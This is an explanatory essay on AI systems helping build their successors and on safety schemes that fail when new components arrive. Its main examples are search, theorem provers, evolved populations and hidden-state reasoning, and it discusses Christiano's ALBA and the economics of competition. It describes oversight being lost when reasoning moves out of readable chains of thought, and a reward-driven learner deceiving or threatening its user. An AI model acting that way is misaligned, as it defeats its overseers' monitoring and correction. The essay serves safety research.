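# AI self-improvement with components that a safety scheme was not designed to cover

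## Why a safety scheme can fail to cover the next improvement

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors by writing code for training runs, proposing experiments and suggesting changes to the software around them. Researchers call it self-modification when a system makes or designs a change to its own weights, code, tools, training method or architecture. The successor may be an altered version of the old system or a new system that the old one designed. Developers who want the successor to keep serving its users need a safety scheme, which is a procedure for building or training the system, together with the assumptions under which that procedure works. Most schemes assume particular techniques. AI research keeps producing new ones, so the most attractive improvement may eventually be one that the scheme does not cover.

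### A research assistant and its rival

Suppose a company has an AI research assistant that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments, and that much of its work goes into the company's own next model. The assistant is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The company set these weights using machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some measure. Much of the later training was reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The reward is based on the judgments of human evaluators, who read the assistant's answers and plans and mark them good or bad.

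The company developed its safety scheme around this arrangement. Evaluators review a wide sample of the network's outputs and mark down deception and recklessness. Auditors test the network on new tasks before each release. The argument for safety is roughly that the outputs users receive resemble ones that people have examined and approved, so the assistant will probably continue to serve its users. This argument is open to objections even for neural networks, but suppose it holds well enough.

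Then a rival attaches a search program to its own network. A search program generates many candidate solutions and compares them by some score, as a chess program compares lines of play. The rival's program generates and scores a hundred thousand research plans for each question, then returns the one with the best score. Within months, the rival's system can do in a week work that takes the assistant a month.

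The company could copy the idea without changing any weights in its network, but its argument for safety would still fail. The best-scoring plan out of a hundred thousand is bound to be unusual, and the evaluators have never rated anything like it. If the score has a flaw, such as favouring plans that merely look thorough, the search will tend to find the plans that exploit it most. The combined system may be harmless, but the company would no longer have its reason for thinking so.

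The trained network and the search program are both components, techniques that contribute to a system's abilities. Logical deduction is another. A program derives conclusions from stated premises by fixed rules, which guarantee that the conclusions are true if the premises are. If the rival had attached a theorem prover, which uses deduction, the company would have faced a different difficulty. A proof of ten thousand lines can be correct at every step and still start from a premise that misdescribes the world, and evaluators used to reading research plans would have little idea where to look for the error.

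### The problem in steps

Stripped of the example, the problem goes as follows.

1. A safety scheme rests on assumptions about the components of the system.
2. AI progress adds components, besides improving the ones already in use.
3. Rivals may adopt a new component as soon as it works, especially if they worry less about safety.
4. The developer of the controlled system must then refuse the component and fall behind, adopt it without assurance, or find a way to adopt it safely.

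Rejecting the conclusion requires denying one of the first three steps. The first would no longer hold if a safety scheme were general enough to work for any component. The third would no longer hold if rivals agreed to wait for one another, since the company could then take as long as it liked over the search program. The second is the hardest to deny, given the history of the field, though nobody can say how often a new component will be strange enough to matter.

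The options in the last step also carry different risks. If the company refuses the new component, its old argument for safety still holds, but fewer people may want to use the system. If it adopts the component without assurance, it is relying on the component happening to be benign, and with a sufficiently capable system it may not get a second chance if that is wrong. Adopting the component safely requires extending the scheme. For instance, the company might have its evaluators rate the plans that the search program selects instead of the network's ordinary output. Someone would then have to produce a safety argument for the extension while the rival is already working four times as fast.

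### Who raised the question

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, laid much of the groundwork in the mid-2010s on a blog about what he called AI control. His *Scalable AI control* defines this as the problem of making AI systems carry out people's wishes as well as the systems' abilities allow. Researchers now mostly call that problem alignment, and usually use "AI control" to mean restricting and monitoring systems that may be untrustworthy. The older sense applies to the company and its assistant.

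Christiano also gave a comparative version of the definition. AI systems may turn out to be better at pursuing other aims than at serving human values, and the task is to make that difference as small as possible. On this version, the difference can grow even if the company's assistant doesn't change. Once the search program works, systems that pursue some other aim have a new source of ability that systems under the company's scheme lack.

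Christiano wanted safety schemes to be scalable, meaning that they keep working as AI improves, but he added that a scheme can only be scalable relative to a particular kind of progress. In his own research he focused on foreseeable developments, which he thought were hard enough to handle, and left completely unanticipated ones for later. He guessed that by the time developers could build AI that does much of anything, they would also know how to build AI that does what they want. He still studied worse trajectories because they exposed research problems that people could work on early.

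The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was working on a related problem, which Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes as building an agent that is willing to modify itself and will, with very high probability, pursue the same goal afterwards. Christiano doubted that this needed much work in advance, but he raised the worry that a careful AI might rightly decline every risky change and be less efficient as a result, while competitors advanced faster and let their systems' values drift.

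Jessica Taylor observed in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) that Christiano's main proposal at the time worked only for systems that learn. The proposal, ALBA, was a plan for training AI under human oversight that earlier versions of the AI help to strengthen. Taylor said it did not extend to forms of cognition that are hard to learn, such as search and logic. Christiano replied that he mostly agreed with her account of his position. At about the same time, Wei Dai asked what an AI should do if other AIs start to improve themselves with components that do not fit its control scheme. He counted this among the problems that he thought nobody could reliably predict and solve ahead of time. Christiano agreed that prediction would be unreliable, but did not see why that should undermine his programme.

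### Where in the system a change can fall

Judging a modification requires knowing which part of the system it changes. Today's AI systems have at least five levels that can be changed.

| Level | What changes | Example from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the network | The company trains the assistant for another month on new evaluations |
| Prompts and memory | The text that the network reads before it answers, including notes from earlier sessions | The assistant adds a note to check the units in every experiment |
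| Tools and surrounding code | The programs that the network can call, and the program that runs the network | Engineers attach the search program |
| Training algorithm | The procedure that adjusts the weights | The assistant designs a procedure that replaces the evaluators' marks with an automatic score |
| Architecture | The layout of the network and the way information flows through it | A new layout replaces the one the company has used for years |

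The levels differ in how easily people can inspect and undo a change. An engineer can read and delete a note in the assistant's memory. A month of training alters billions of numbers that no one can read directly, although the company can keep a copy of the old version to return to. A new architecture usually requires training a new network from scratch, so the old network's behavior is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

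*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) instead separates hardware, learning, code and the goal system, with around thirty sublevels in total. Hardware is a useful addition, since faster chips can make the whole system more capable without changing any of the five levels above. The separate goal system fits less well, because the company's assistant has no module that holds its goals. Its goals depend on its weights, its instructions and how the company trained it, so a change at almost any level might shift them.

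Turchin also argues that returns diminish at each level while gains on different levels multiply, so doubling a system's performance at one level and tripling it at another would make it six times better. He offers no measurements for most of this model. If it is right, the company could review a faster chip, a better prompt and a new tool separately and approve each because its gain is small, yet their combined gain could take the assistant past the point where its evaluators can judge its work.

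### Better parts and new parts

Whether the safety scheme covers a change depends more on whether the change improves a known component or adds an unfamiliar one than on the level at which it is made. Another month of the same training changes every weight in the network, but the scheme's designers planned for that kind of change. The search program invalidates the argument for safety even though it is just another tool outside the network.

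A safety scheme can fail even when no new component is added, because a known component can become more capable. Christiano gives the example of a reinforcement learner whose user controls its reward with a button, pressing it after each task done well. This would work fine with a weak learner. If the learner can plan parties better than the user can judge the plans, the user gets plans that look good but may not be good. A stronger learner also has reason to deceive or threaten the user, because it pursues the reward.

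But the scheme's designers could have foreseen that failure, because reinforcement learning was part of the design and they could ask what would happen if it became much better at earning reward. They would not have asked a similar question about the search program, because they were not thinking about search at all. They probably never wrote down their assumption that users would receive the network's ordinary output.

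A component is unfamiliar to a safety scheme if the scheme's argument for safety does not extend to it. Search is one of the oldest techniques in AI, and the company's engineers may know it thoroughly, but it is unfamiliar to their scheme in this sense. A scheme's coverage is the set of components, and of improvements to them, for which its argument still holds.

Turchin's distinction between evolutionary and revolutionary self-improvement is independent of this one. He expects AI systems to prefer evolutionary changes, which would somewhat reassure the company. But a search program can also develop in small steps, none of which looks like the addition of a new component. For example, the assistant might first draft three plans and pick one, then draft thirty, and a year later draft a hundred thousand.

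### AI's present share of AI research

When people did nearly all the work of AI research, they also chose every modification. That has begun to change, and most of the figures on this shift come from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay on the subject by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Nolan (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the company was then preparing to go public and also urging an industry-wide pause in AI development, so it had more than one interest in how readers interpreted its figures.

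According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share is weak evidence of who decides what code to write. A test that Anthropic repeats at each model release comes closer to self-improvement. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The goal and the checks are fixed in advance, so this is a clean example of improving a known component.

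Claude has also worked on a less well-defined problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers worked on it for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Claude-powered agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

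By September, Anthropic was publishing a broader measure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in Engadget. The percentage depends on what Anthropic counts as "leading".

A newer and at least partly independent estimate comes from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes it harder for others to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI is speeding up the research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, so the doubling does not measure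 AI's own contribution. He said METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

AI systems now seem to be much better at improving known components than at inventing unfamiliar ones. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental and says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. One of its examples is the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use. Anthropic thinks the current trend is unlikely to stall, but says that if it did, further progress might require an architecture that replaces the Transformer. A developer whose safety scheme assumed Transformers would then have to choose between forgoing that progress and adopting an architecture its scheme did not cover.

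## Stating which components a safety scheme covers

The company in the example discovered its safety scheme's assumptions only when a rival did something different. It could have written them down beforehand, stating which components the scheme covers, how far each may improve, and how much extra work an improvement may require. Christiano addressed all three points in his writings from the 2010s, and one of his proposals, ALBA, has a scope definite enough to examine in detail.

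### Scalable relative to what

Christiano wants to minimise the gap between how well AI systems serve human values and how well they pursue other aims. This gap is hard to measure because some aims are easier to satisfy than others. An AI whose only aim is a large number in a bank account has an easier task than one whose aim is for people to live well. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano therefore measures the gap on intermediate goals that agents with very different values would share, such as protecting their own computers. If an AI that works for its users can do this as well as an AI that works for something else, the gap is closed in the sense that matters most to him. He thinks catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue such shared goals on people's behalf.

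Christiano ties scalability to particular kinds of progress because AI does not advance along a single scale of capability. He starts with simple kinds that anyone can foresee:

- faster computers
- better optimisation strategies, which find good settings for a network's weights more effectively
- richer classes of model, which can represent more and are easier to train

He places existing but impractical techniques further out, then specific abilities that AI might acquire, and finally developments that nobody has anticipated. A scheme that covers unanticipated developments would have to assume almost nothing about them.

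For systems that learn from explicit feedback, Christiano suggested imagining a learner that always chooses the output with the highest possible reward. A scheme that would fail with this learner relies on real learners being weaker. The company's scheme fails because this learner would give evaluators whatever answer they would mark highest, including a false one that they could not recognise as false. For this test, Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning stays dominant and that nobody gets better at designing rewards. He considered continued dominance plausible but unlikely, and a standstill in reward design implausible. He held reward design fixed because he wanted to study it.

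Almost any scheme needs some adaptation when AI improves, so Christiano also set a limit on the work. He would accept making future systems 1% harder to deploy, or a constant amount of work for each new application. A scheme fails the test if it depends on insights that nobody has had yet, on an unknown and possibly large amount of work, or on work that is large compared with all AI research. In *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a collection of essays on his later approach, he set a stricter standard, that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. A review that takes fifty working days would meet this standard if it still took fifty days as the projects under review grew from five hundred days to fifty thousand.

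A safety scheme can fail to scale by producing an AI that serves its own ends better than its user's. For example, the learner with the reward button plans parties that only look good to its user, but if it earned its own income from parties, it would use its full ability to make them profitable. Christiano wants to close this gap.

His other example is a car driven by a network that predicts what a human driver would do. Even if this works tolerably, the network will copy the human's delay of some hundreds of milliseconds between seeing brake lights and braking, however good its predictions become. At 30 metres per second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A system that works out its own way of driving smoothly and avoiding crashes doesn't copy this delay, so the imitator falls further behind as AI improves, even if it never does anything its makers would object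 to.

### A different problem for each system

In slides from January 2017, also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano turns the gap into a design task. He starts with a "benchmark AI", the most capable system that someone could build from the available ingredients without regard to safety. The task is to build an "aligned analog" from the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark AI, and must remain so as the ingredients improve.

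According to a note on the slide, this is a different problem for each possible AI. Before the rival's discovery, the company's benchmark system was a network trained as hard as possible on whatever reward worked best. Afterwards, it was a network plus a search program, and the company had no counterpart to that. The requirement about improving ingredients would not have helped, because it covers only better versions of ingredients already on the list. A developer who claims that a scheme is scalable should therefore be able to list the ingredients it covers.

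### ALBA, a scheme with a definite scope

ALBA, which Christiano proposed in 2016, lists few components. The *Scalable AI control* slides sketch it as a fragment of program code that imports reinforcement learning as a ready-made capability, then begins a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent" that takes a human expert as its input. Christiano leaves the improvement of reinforcement learning to other people and works on supplying the reward.

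The reward is hard to supply because a person cannot reliably judge a learner much more capable than they are. ALBA deals with this by raising the judge's capability along with the learner's.

1. A human expert trains a weak agent. The expert can demonstrate the task, give feedback, or let the agent infer the expert's aims from their behaviour.
2. The expert and the agent work together and take longer over each decision, so that they decide better than the agent would alone. Christiano calls this amplification.
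3. This slow team trains a new agent to make similarly good decisions quickly, a step now usually known as distillation.
4. The expert teams up with the new agent, and the process repeats.

This produces two sequences. Call the agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the teams B₁, B₂, B₃, with B₀ standing for the expert alone. B₀ trains A₁, the expert and A₁ together form B₁, B₁ trains A₂, and so on. The argument that every agent is aligned is then an induction, which needs two claims to hold at each round:

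- Oversight: if Bₙ₋₁ is aligned, and Aₙ is less capable than Bₙ₋₁, then Bₙ₋₁ can train Aₙ to be aligned.
- Bootstrapping: if Aₙ is aligned, then Bₙ is aligned as well and is more capable than Aₙ.

The expert is aligned with their own wishes. Oversight preserves this alignment in A₁, and bootstrapping preserves it in B₁. The two claims then imply that every later system in the sequences is aligned too.

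The oversight claim limits how capable each agent can be. Suppose A₁ scores 10 on some measure of capability and B₁ scores 15. The developer can train A₂ to 14, which improves on A₁, but not to 20, because B₁, its trainer, could no longer judge it. The two claims do not determine how capable later agents become. If the agents gain 4 points in the first round, 2 in the next, then 1, and the gains keep halving, they never pass 18, and a rival who trains one unrestricted learner may go well beyond that.

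A single score also leaves out part of the difficulty, for the reason Christiano gives against a single scale of capability. An agent could be worse than its trainers at planning experiments but better at writing persuasive reports about those experiments. The ceiling has to apply to every ability that would help an agent mislead its trainers.

The bootstrapping claim is the harder of the two to support. When a person consults an AI system at length, the pair often does better than the system alone, but ALBA requires this in every round, including rounds in which the agent far surpasses the person. Taylor objected in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* that analysing this step requires a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no existing model would make such a scheme work. Christiano expected an argument from plausible empirical assumptions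 backed by very good evidence, not a formal proof. His *Iterated Amplification* still lists capability amplification among the parts researchers have to fill in.

Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each round has an independent 2% chance of producing a misaligned agent, the chance that twenty rounds in a row succeed is about 67%. Whether an agent counts as "aligned" can also depend on how capable it is. If a reward matches people's wishes only in ordinary situations, an agent too weak to bring about any other situation would pass as aligned, but a stronger agent with the same reward could create situations in which the reward conflicts with those wishes. The property that each agent passes on may therefore not be enough to keep a stronger successor aligned.

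ALBA's coverage follows from what it assumes about the learner:

- The learner acquires its abilities by getting better at an objective that its trainer defines through feedback or demonstration.
- The developer can keep it less capable than its trainer.
- It behaves acceptably on inputs unlike those it met in training, which the slides list as the problem of robust learning.
- It can learn from a small number of judgments, since a slow team cannot assess everything it does.
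- It is transparent enough for the trainer to see more than its final answers.

Faster computers and better training algorithms leave these assumptions mostly intact, though they make the ceiling harder to enforce. Techniques outside learning can break those assumptions. According to the slides, extending ALBA to anything beyond model-free reinforcement learning needs more work. A model-free learner finds out which actions earn reward without using an explicit model of the world to plan ahead, so the 2017 version does not cover even ordinary planning.

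A safety scheme might be able to cover more components indirectly. In a blog post copied to Arbital, Christiano argued that an aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could oversee the training of an efficient one. A developer could build a slow but safe system that uses a new component, then train a fast network to match its decisions. Overseeing the training makes the data more expensive to gather, and data can be a large part of a system's total cost, but Christiano's best guess was that developers could keep the increase minimal. The approach works only if a network can learn to do what the component does, which Taylor doubted for search and logic.

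### Whether to fix the scope in advance

Anyone who names the components in advance is relying on a prediction about what future AI will contain. Christiano argues for doing so anyway, focusing on what he calls prosaic AI, which means generally capable systems that people build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance that people would build prosaic AI at more than 10%, and thought that even if they didn't, the systems they did build would probably share many of the same techniques.

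He saw little reason to wait for more information. Researchers could already write code that might produce a very capable reinforcement learner if they ran it on enough computers, but they could not write code that would make the learner serve human values. He thought that having the finished system might let them work several times faster but would not give them the idea they lacked.

Christiano also put a bound on how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn which design is right. In the worst case, every possible design needs its own approach to alignment. If researchers prepare for the most likely design, which has probability *p*, their work will apply with probability *p*, so knowing the right design from the start could make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is a quarter, that is a factor of four, which would be a poor reason to do nothing in the meantime. But the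 bound only justifies starting early if some design is fairly likely. With two hundred equally likely designs, the factor is two hundred, and waiting looks sensible. Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, and that there were few of those.

Timing strengthens his case, because powerful AI is more likely to consist of known techniques if it arrives soon, and work done in advance also matters most in that scenario. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might matter ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it came later.

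One objection is that the list may omit the most important component. Taylor described several cases in which people might have reason to expect a system to be powerful but be unable to explain its power as learning. For instance, its designers might have copied the organisation of the human brain, or might understand reasoning well enough to program it directly. Christiano agreed that AI has drivers other than learning, but replied that learning was the dominant one and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. He added that learning was where he got stuck when he tried to analyse the alternatives. In later essays, he also argues that a scheme is more likely to handle techniques people cannot foresee if it handles all the ones they can.

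That last argument is weaker than it looks. The techniques that researchers can foresee resemble one another because the same field produced them, and a technique may be hard to foresee because it does not resemble them. Still, the decade since 2016 has largely matched Christiano's expectations. The frontier models of 2026 are all Transformers, and a developer who had prepared for large networks with reinforcement learning would have prepared for most of what happened. But people did nearly all of that research, and AI systems that search through unusual designs might find unfamiliar components more often. It seems right to list the known components and treat any other component as outside the scheme until someone has made the argument for including it.

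### Six changes to the research assistant

Christiano's limit on extra work can be used to sort proposed changes into three groups. A change is covered if the company's argument for safety still holds without changes. It is covered with work if the argument needs a repair, and the company can say beforehand what the repair is and roughly how much work it will take. It is outside the scheme if the repair depends on an idea nobody has yet, or on an amount of work nobody can estimate. The verdicts below apply to the company's scheme of human ratings and audits.

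| Change to the assistant | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A larger network of the same design | Covered within limits | Evaluators can still judge the answers |
| A better optimiser | Covered within limits | The marks leave little room for answers that only look good |
| Tree search over a learned world model | Covered with work | Evaluators rate the plans that the search selects, and engineers check the model's predictions |
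| A theorem prover | Covered with work for code, outside for claims about the world | People can check the premises |
| An evolved population | Outside | Evaluators' marks do not decide which programs survive |
| Reasoning in hidden states | Outside | Reviewers lose the text that they read |

A larger network and a better optimiser are the sort of progress that Christiano called foreseeable, and the company's scheme handles both for a while. They become dangerous once the assistant's work surpasses what evaluators can assess, so the company should state the scheme's limits in terms it can measure. For example, it might decide that the scheme covers a new model as long as ordinary evaluators agree with a slower expert panel on nineteen out of twenty sampled answers. A better optimiser needs close attention because it can raise the assistant's marks without enlarging the network, and some of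 the gain may come from flaws in the marking.

Tree search explores branching sequences of possible actions, and here it relies on a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from each action. The company can at least identify the repairs, which are new ratings for the selected plans and tests of the world model's predictions. It is harder to tell whether these are enough, because the search can now exploit errors in the world model as well as flaws in the ratings.

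A theorem prover gets two verdicts, depending on its use, because the company can check some premises and not others. Engineers who want a proof that a program never writes outside its own folder can read the formal statement of that requirement and let a small, well-tested program check each step of the proof, which is a limited amount of work. But if the assistant derives a research plan from ten thousand premises about biology, checking them may take more effort than doing the research.

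For an evolved population, much depends on how its members are selected. Engineers can use evolution as a training algorithm by making many copies of the network with small random changes and keeping the copies that evaluators score highest. Evaluators still set the objective, so this is close to a change of optimiser. The table refers to a less orderly process, in which many programs compete and reproduce in one shared environment. Taylor describes a version in which dividing the world into separate trials would make the process less efficient. Without separate trials, nobody can score each program on its own, and selection favours programs that are good at surviving. Christiano suggested that one might analyse evolution as a mixture of selection and deliberation and build an aligned version from that analysis. Until someone does, the company cannot say how much work a repair would take.

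### Reasoning in hidden states

Suppose the assistant, like many current models, writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The company also has reviewers who read this text for signs that the assistant is planning to deceive someone or has misunderstood its task. A new architecture then lets the assistant do most of this reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, and write only the conclusion.

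The reviewers had been relying on the way a Transformer passes information between its layers. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, but information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that has reached the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the network has written.

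This limits how long the network can reason without writing. If each layer of a hundred-layer network can carry out one step of an argument, a problem with a thousand steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes through the layers, and the network has to carry its progress between passes in text. On hard enough problems, some of the reasoning therefore appears in text that people can read. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and conclude that the opportunity for oversight is real but fragile.

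It is also incomplete, because a network can do short pieces of reasoning entirely within its layers, and the text it writes may omit or misdescribe what led to its answer. Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods, and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Even for a Transformer, the company could not treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof that the answer is safe.

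The new architecture removes the limit by feeding hidden states from the top of the network back to the bottom. Developers might want this simply because a hidden state is a long list of numbers and can carry far more information than one token. The network can now take a thousand dependent steps without writing anything. Its answers might be just as honest as before, and evaluators can still rate them, so the rest of the company's scheme still works. But reviewers have nothing to read between the question and the answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore urge developers to consider how a new architecture would affect monitoring before adopting it.

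The company could ask the assistant to summarise its hidden reasoning afterwards, but the summary would be one more output, and the assistant no longer needs to write it to solve the problem. Tools that translate hidden states into something readable would be a better replacement, but the company would first have to show that they detect what the reviewers used to catch. The change counts as outside the scheme because the company cannot estimate how long that research would take.

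Like search, hidden reasoning could be added in small steps. One version of a model might make two passes through its layers between written tokens, and the next version might make eight. To prevent that drift, the company could include in its statement of coverage a maximum number of passes between written tokens.

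## Estimating the cost of refusing a component that rivals adopt

If the company with the research assistant doesn't adopt the search program, it keeps its argument for safety but may lose customers to the rival, which may also make important discoveries first. Whether the company can withstand this depends mostly on how much the program adds and how long the rival is the only one using it.

### How a few defectors can overtake a careful majority

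Christiano gave a short version of the competitive argument in 2016. If every developer agrees to deploy only AI systems handicapped enough for people to control, any developer that skimps on the handicap gains an economic advantage over the rest. If unrestricted systems are very powerful, the advantage is large, and even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but he saw a significant risk that it would not, especially if AI progress were surprisingly fast or the political situation tense.

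In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), Christiano accepted that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, since other technologies may one day be as dangerous as AI. He still expected the work to have a high impact. A safe version of the search program would help the company in the same limited way, by removing one reason to compete unsafely until the next component came along.

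The argument is about influence, meaning anything that lets a developer affect the future, such as money, users, computing power, knowledge or political weight. Losing a little influence is not a disaster, but the worry is that it keeps moving towards whoever cares least about safety.

### Copying a rival's strategy but not its aims

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) later stated an assumption that would have to hold for careful actors to keep their share. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans would need to have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that the group can decide how to use later.

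The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy themselves. The analogy with AI is loose, and the assumption can fail in several ways. One is when a company refuses a component that its rival adopts. The rival's strategy includes running the search program, and the company has no equivalent until it has a safe version.

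Taylor had already tried to write down the premises behind this way of thinking. Her list in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, which she called a caricature of his views, runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents first gather influence and later use it to bring about what they value.
2. How an agent gathers influence and what it does with it afterwards can vary independently.
3. An agent's power at the end of the first phase depends on its starting power and on how effectively it expands.
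4. The outcome is good if agents with good aims then hold the vast majority of power.
5. Almost all powerful actors start with good values.
6. Choosing a good use for the influence is not hard.
7. Powerful actors cannot coordinate, so each has to expand alone.
8. Some powerful actors have bad values.
9. Good actors can anticipate and copy the bad ones' ways of expanding while keeping their own aims.

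If these premises hold, good actors do reasonably well by working out how bad actors will expand and doing the same. A component outside the safety scheme breaks the last premise, but Taylor also doubted others. Power can corrupt people, so a company that spends years matching its rival may not keep its original aims. She also thought that most of today's powerful interests would choose poorly how to use their influence, mainly because they don't understand such abstract questions well. And she objected to treating power as a single quantity, because knowledge can make someone influential even with few resources, and having many resources gives other people a reason to deceive you.

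Christiano replied that his notion of influence is compatible with all of that, because it covers how an actor fares in whatever contests arise, including science, economic competition, persuasion and war. This breadth makes the notion hard to fault, but it is also difficult to measure because no figure exists for the company's total influence.

Wei Dai raised a problem that remains even if both sides have the same components. Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, which means roughly that they let their users correct them and stay in charge. But users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, particularly if unaligned AIs are around to exploit them. Users may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

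Christiano answered that users would not have to dictate each step. They might want the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow preferences when he argued for safety and much broader ones when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano replied that the narrow preferences applied to an intermediate training step, in which the AI is not supposed to surpass its overseer, and that the deployed system would know as much about useful resources as an unaligned one. Dai and others still found this explanation confusing. If Dai is right, using even a safe version of the search program could put the company at a disadvantage, because its staff would reject good plans that they could not understand.

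### One refusal and ten refusals

The figures below are invented for illustration. Two developers start as equals and divide all influence in proportion to the efficiency of their AI systems. If the careful developer's efficiency is *c* and the rival's is *r*, the careful one's share is *c*/(*c* + *r*).

Suppose the careful developer has an aligned counterpart to everything its rival runs, with an overhead of 1%. Its efficiency is 0.99 against the rival's 1, so its share is 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%. If it instead refuses a component that makes the rival 30% more efficient, its share is 1/2.3, or 43.5%, and it is still a major developer. If it refuses ten such components in succession and the gains multiply, the rival becomes 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, times as efficient.

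| What the careful developer does | Rival's efficiency relative to its own | Careful developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything safely, with a 1% overhead | 1.01 | 49.7% |
| Adopts ten components safely, with a 1% overhead on each | 1.11 | 47.5% |
| Refuses one component | 1.3 | 43.5% |
| Refuses ten components | 13.8 | 6.8% |
| Refuses ten, after starting with twice the rival's resources | 13.8 | 12.7% |
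| Refuses ten, each adding half as much as the one before | 1.73 | 36.6% |
| Adopts each component two years late, with one new component a year | at most 1.69 | at least 37.2% |

The last row shows why a late safe version is much better than none. The careful developer is never more than two components behind, however long the contest lasts, while a developer that keeps refusing falls further behind with each component it refuses.

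Even a short delay lastingly reduces a careful developer's share of resources if developers reinvest what they gain. Suppose two developers start with equal resources. The careful one refuses a component and its resources grow by 20% a year, while its rival adopts the component and grows 30% faster, at 26% a year. After two years the careful developer holds 47.6% of their combined resources. If a safe version of the component arrives then, the developer's share stops falling but does not recover. If none arrives, the share after twenty years is 27.4%.

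A careful developer that is ahead can refuse only a limited number of components before its rival overtakes it. With twice the rival's resources, it can refuse two and stay ahead, but refusing a third puts it behind. With ten times the rival's resources, it can refuse eight and stay ahead.

Diminishing returns help more, because they cap the total loss. In the row where each component adds half as much as the one before, a developer that refused a hundred components would lose hardly more than one that refused ten. But influence may also grow more than proportionally with efficiency. Customers who can choose freely tend to buy the best system, so a small difference in quality can decide most sales. If influence were proportional to the fifth power of efficiency, a single refusal would cut the careful developer's share to 21.2%.

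### What estimates of AI progress say about one component

The 30% in the illustration was arbitrary. The closest thing to a measurement comes from research on algorithmic progress, which is usually defined as the rate of decline in the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. To separate better algorithms from greater computing power, they then used the equation

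*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability and *F* is the number of calculations used in training. The constant *k* says how much capability rises with computing power, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

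These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families, all Llama models from Meta, with four models in each. The three families gave different values of *k*, and the resulting estimates of yearly progress range from no improvement to a factor of fifty.

Still, as a rough estimate from the equation, a 30% gain in training efficiency raises capability by 0.168 × ln 1.3, or about 0.044 units. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so refusing such a component would set a developer back by roughly a month, and refusing ten would set it back by almost ten months. The ten most capable models at the time lay within about 0.2 units of one another, from which Ho and colleagues inferred that the leading laboratories were probably a few months apart. A developer at the top could then refuse about four such components before dropping to tenth place.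 It could also offset one refusal by spending 30% more on computing power. None of these estimates measures how much influence a developer loses by being a month behind.

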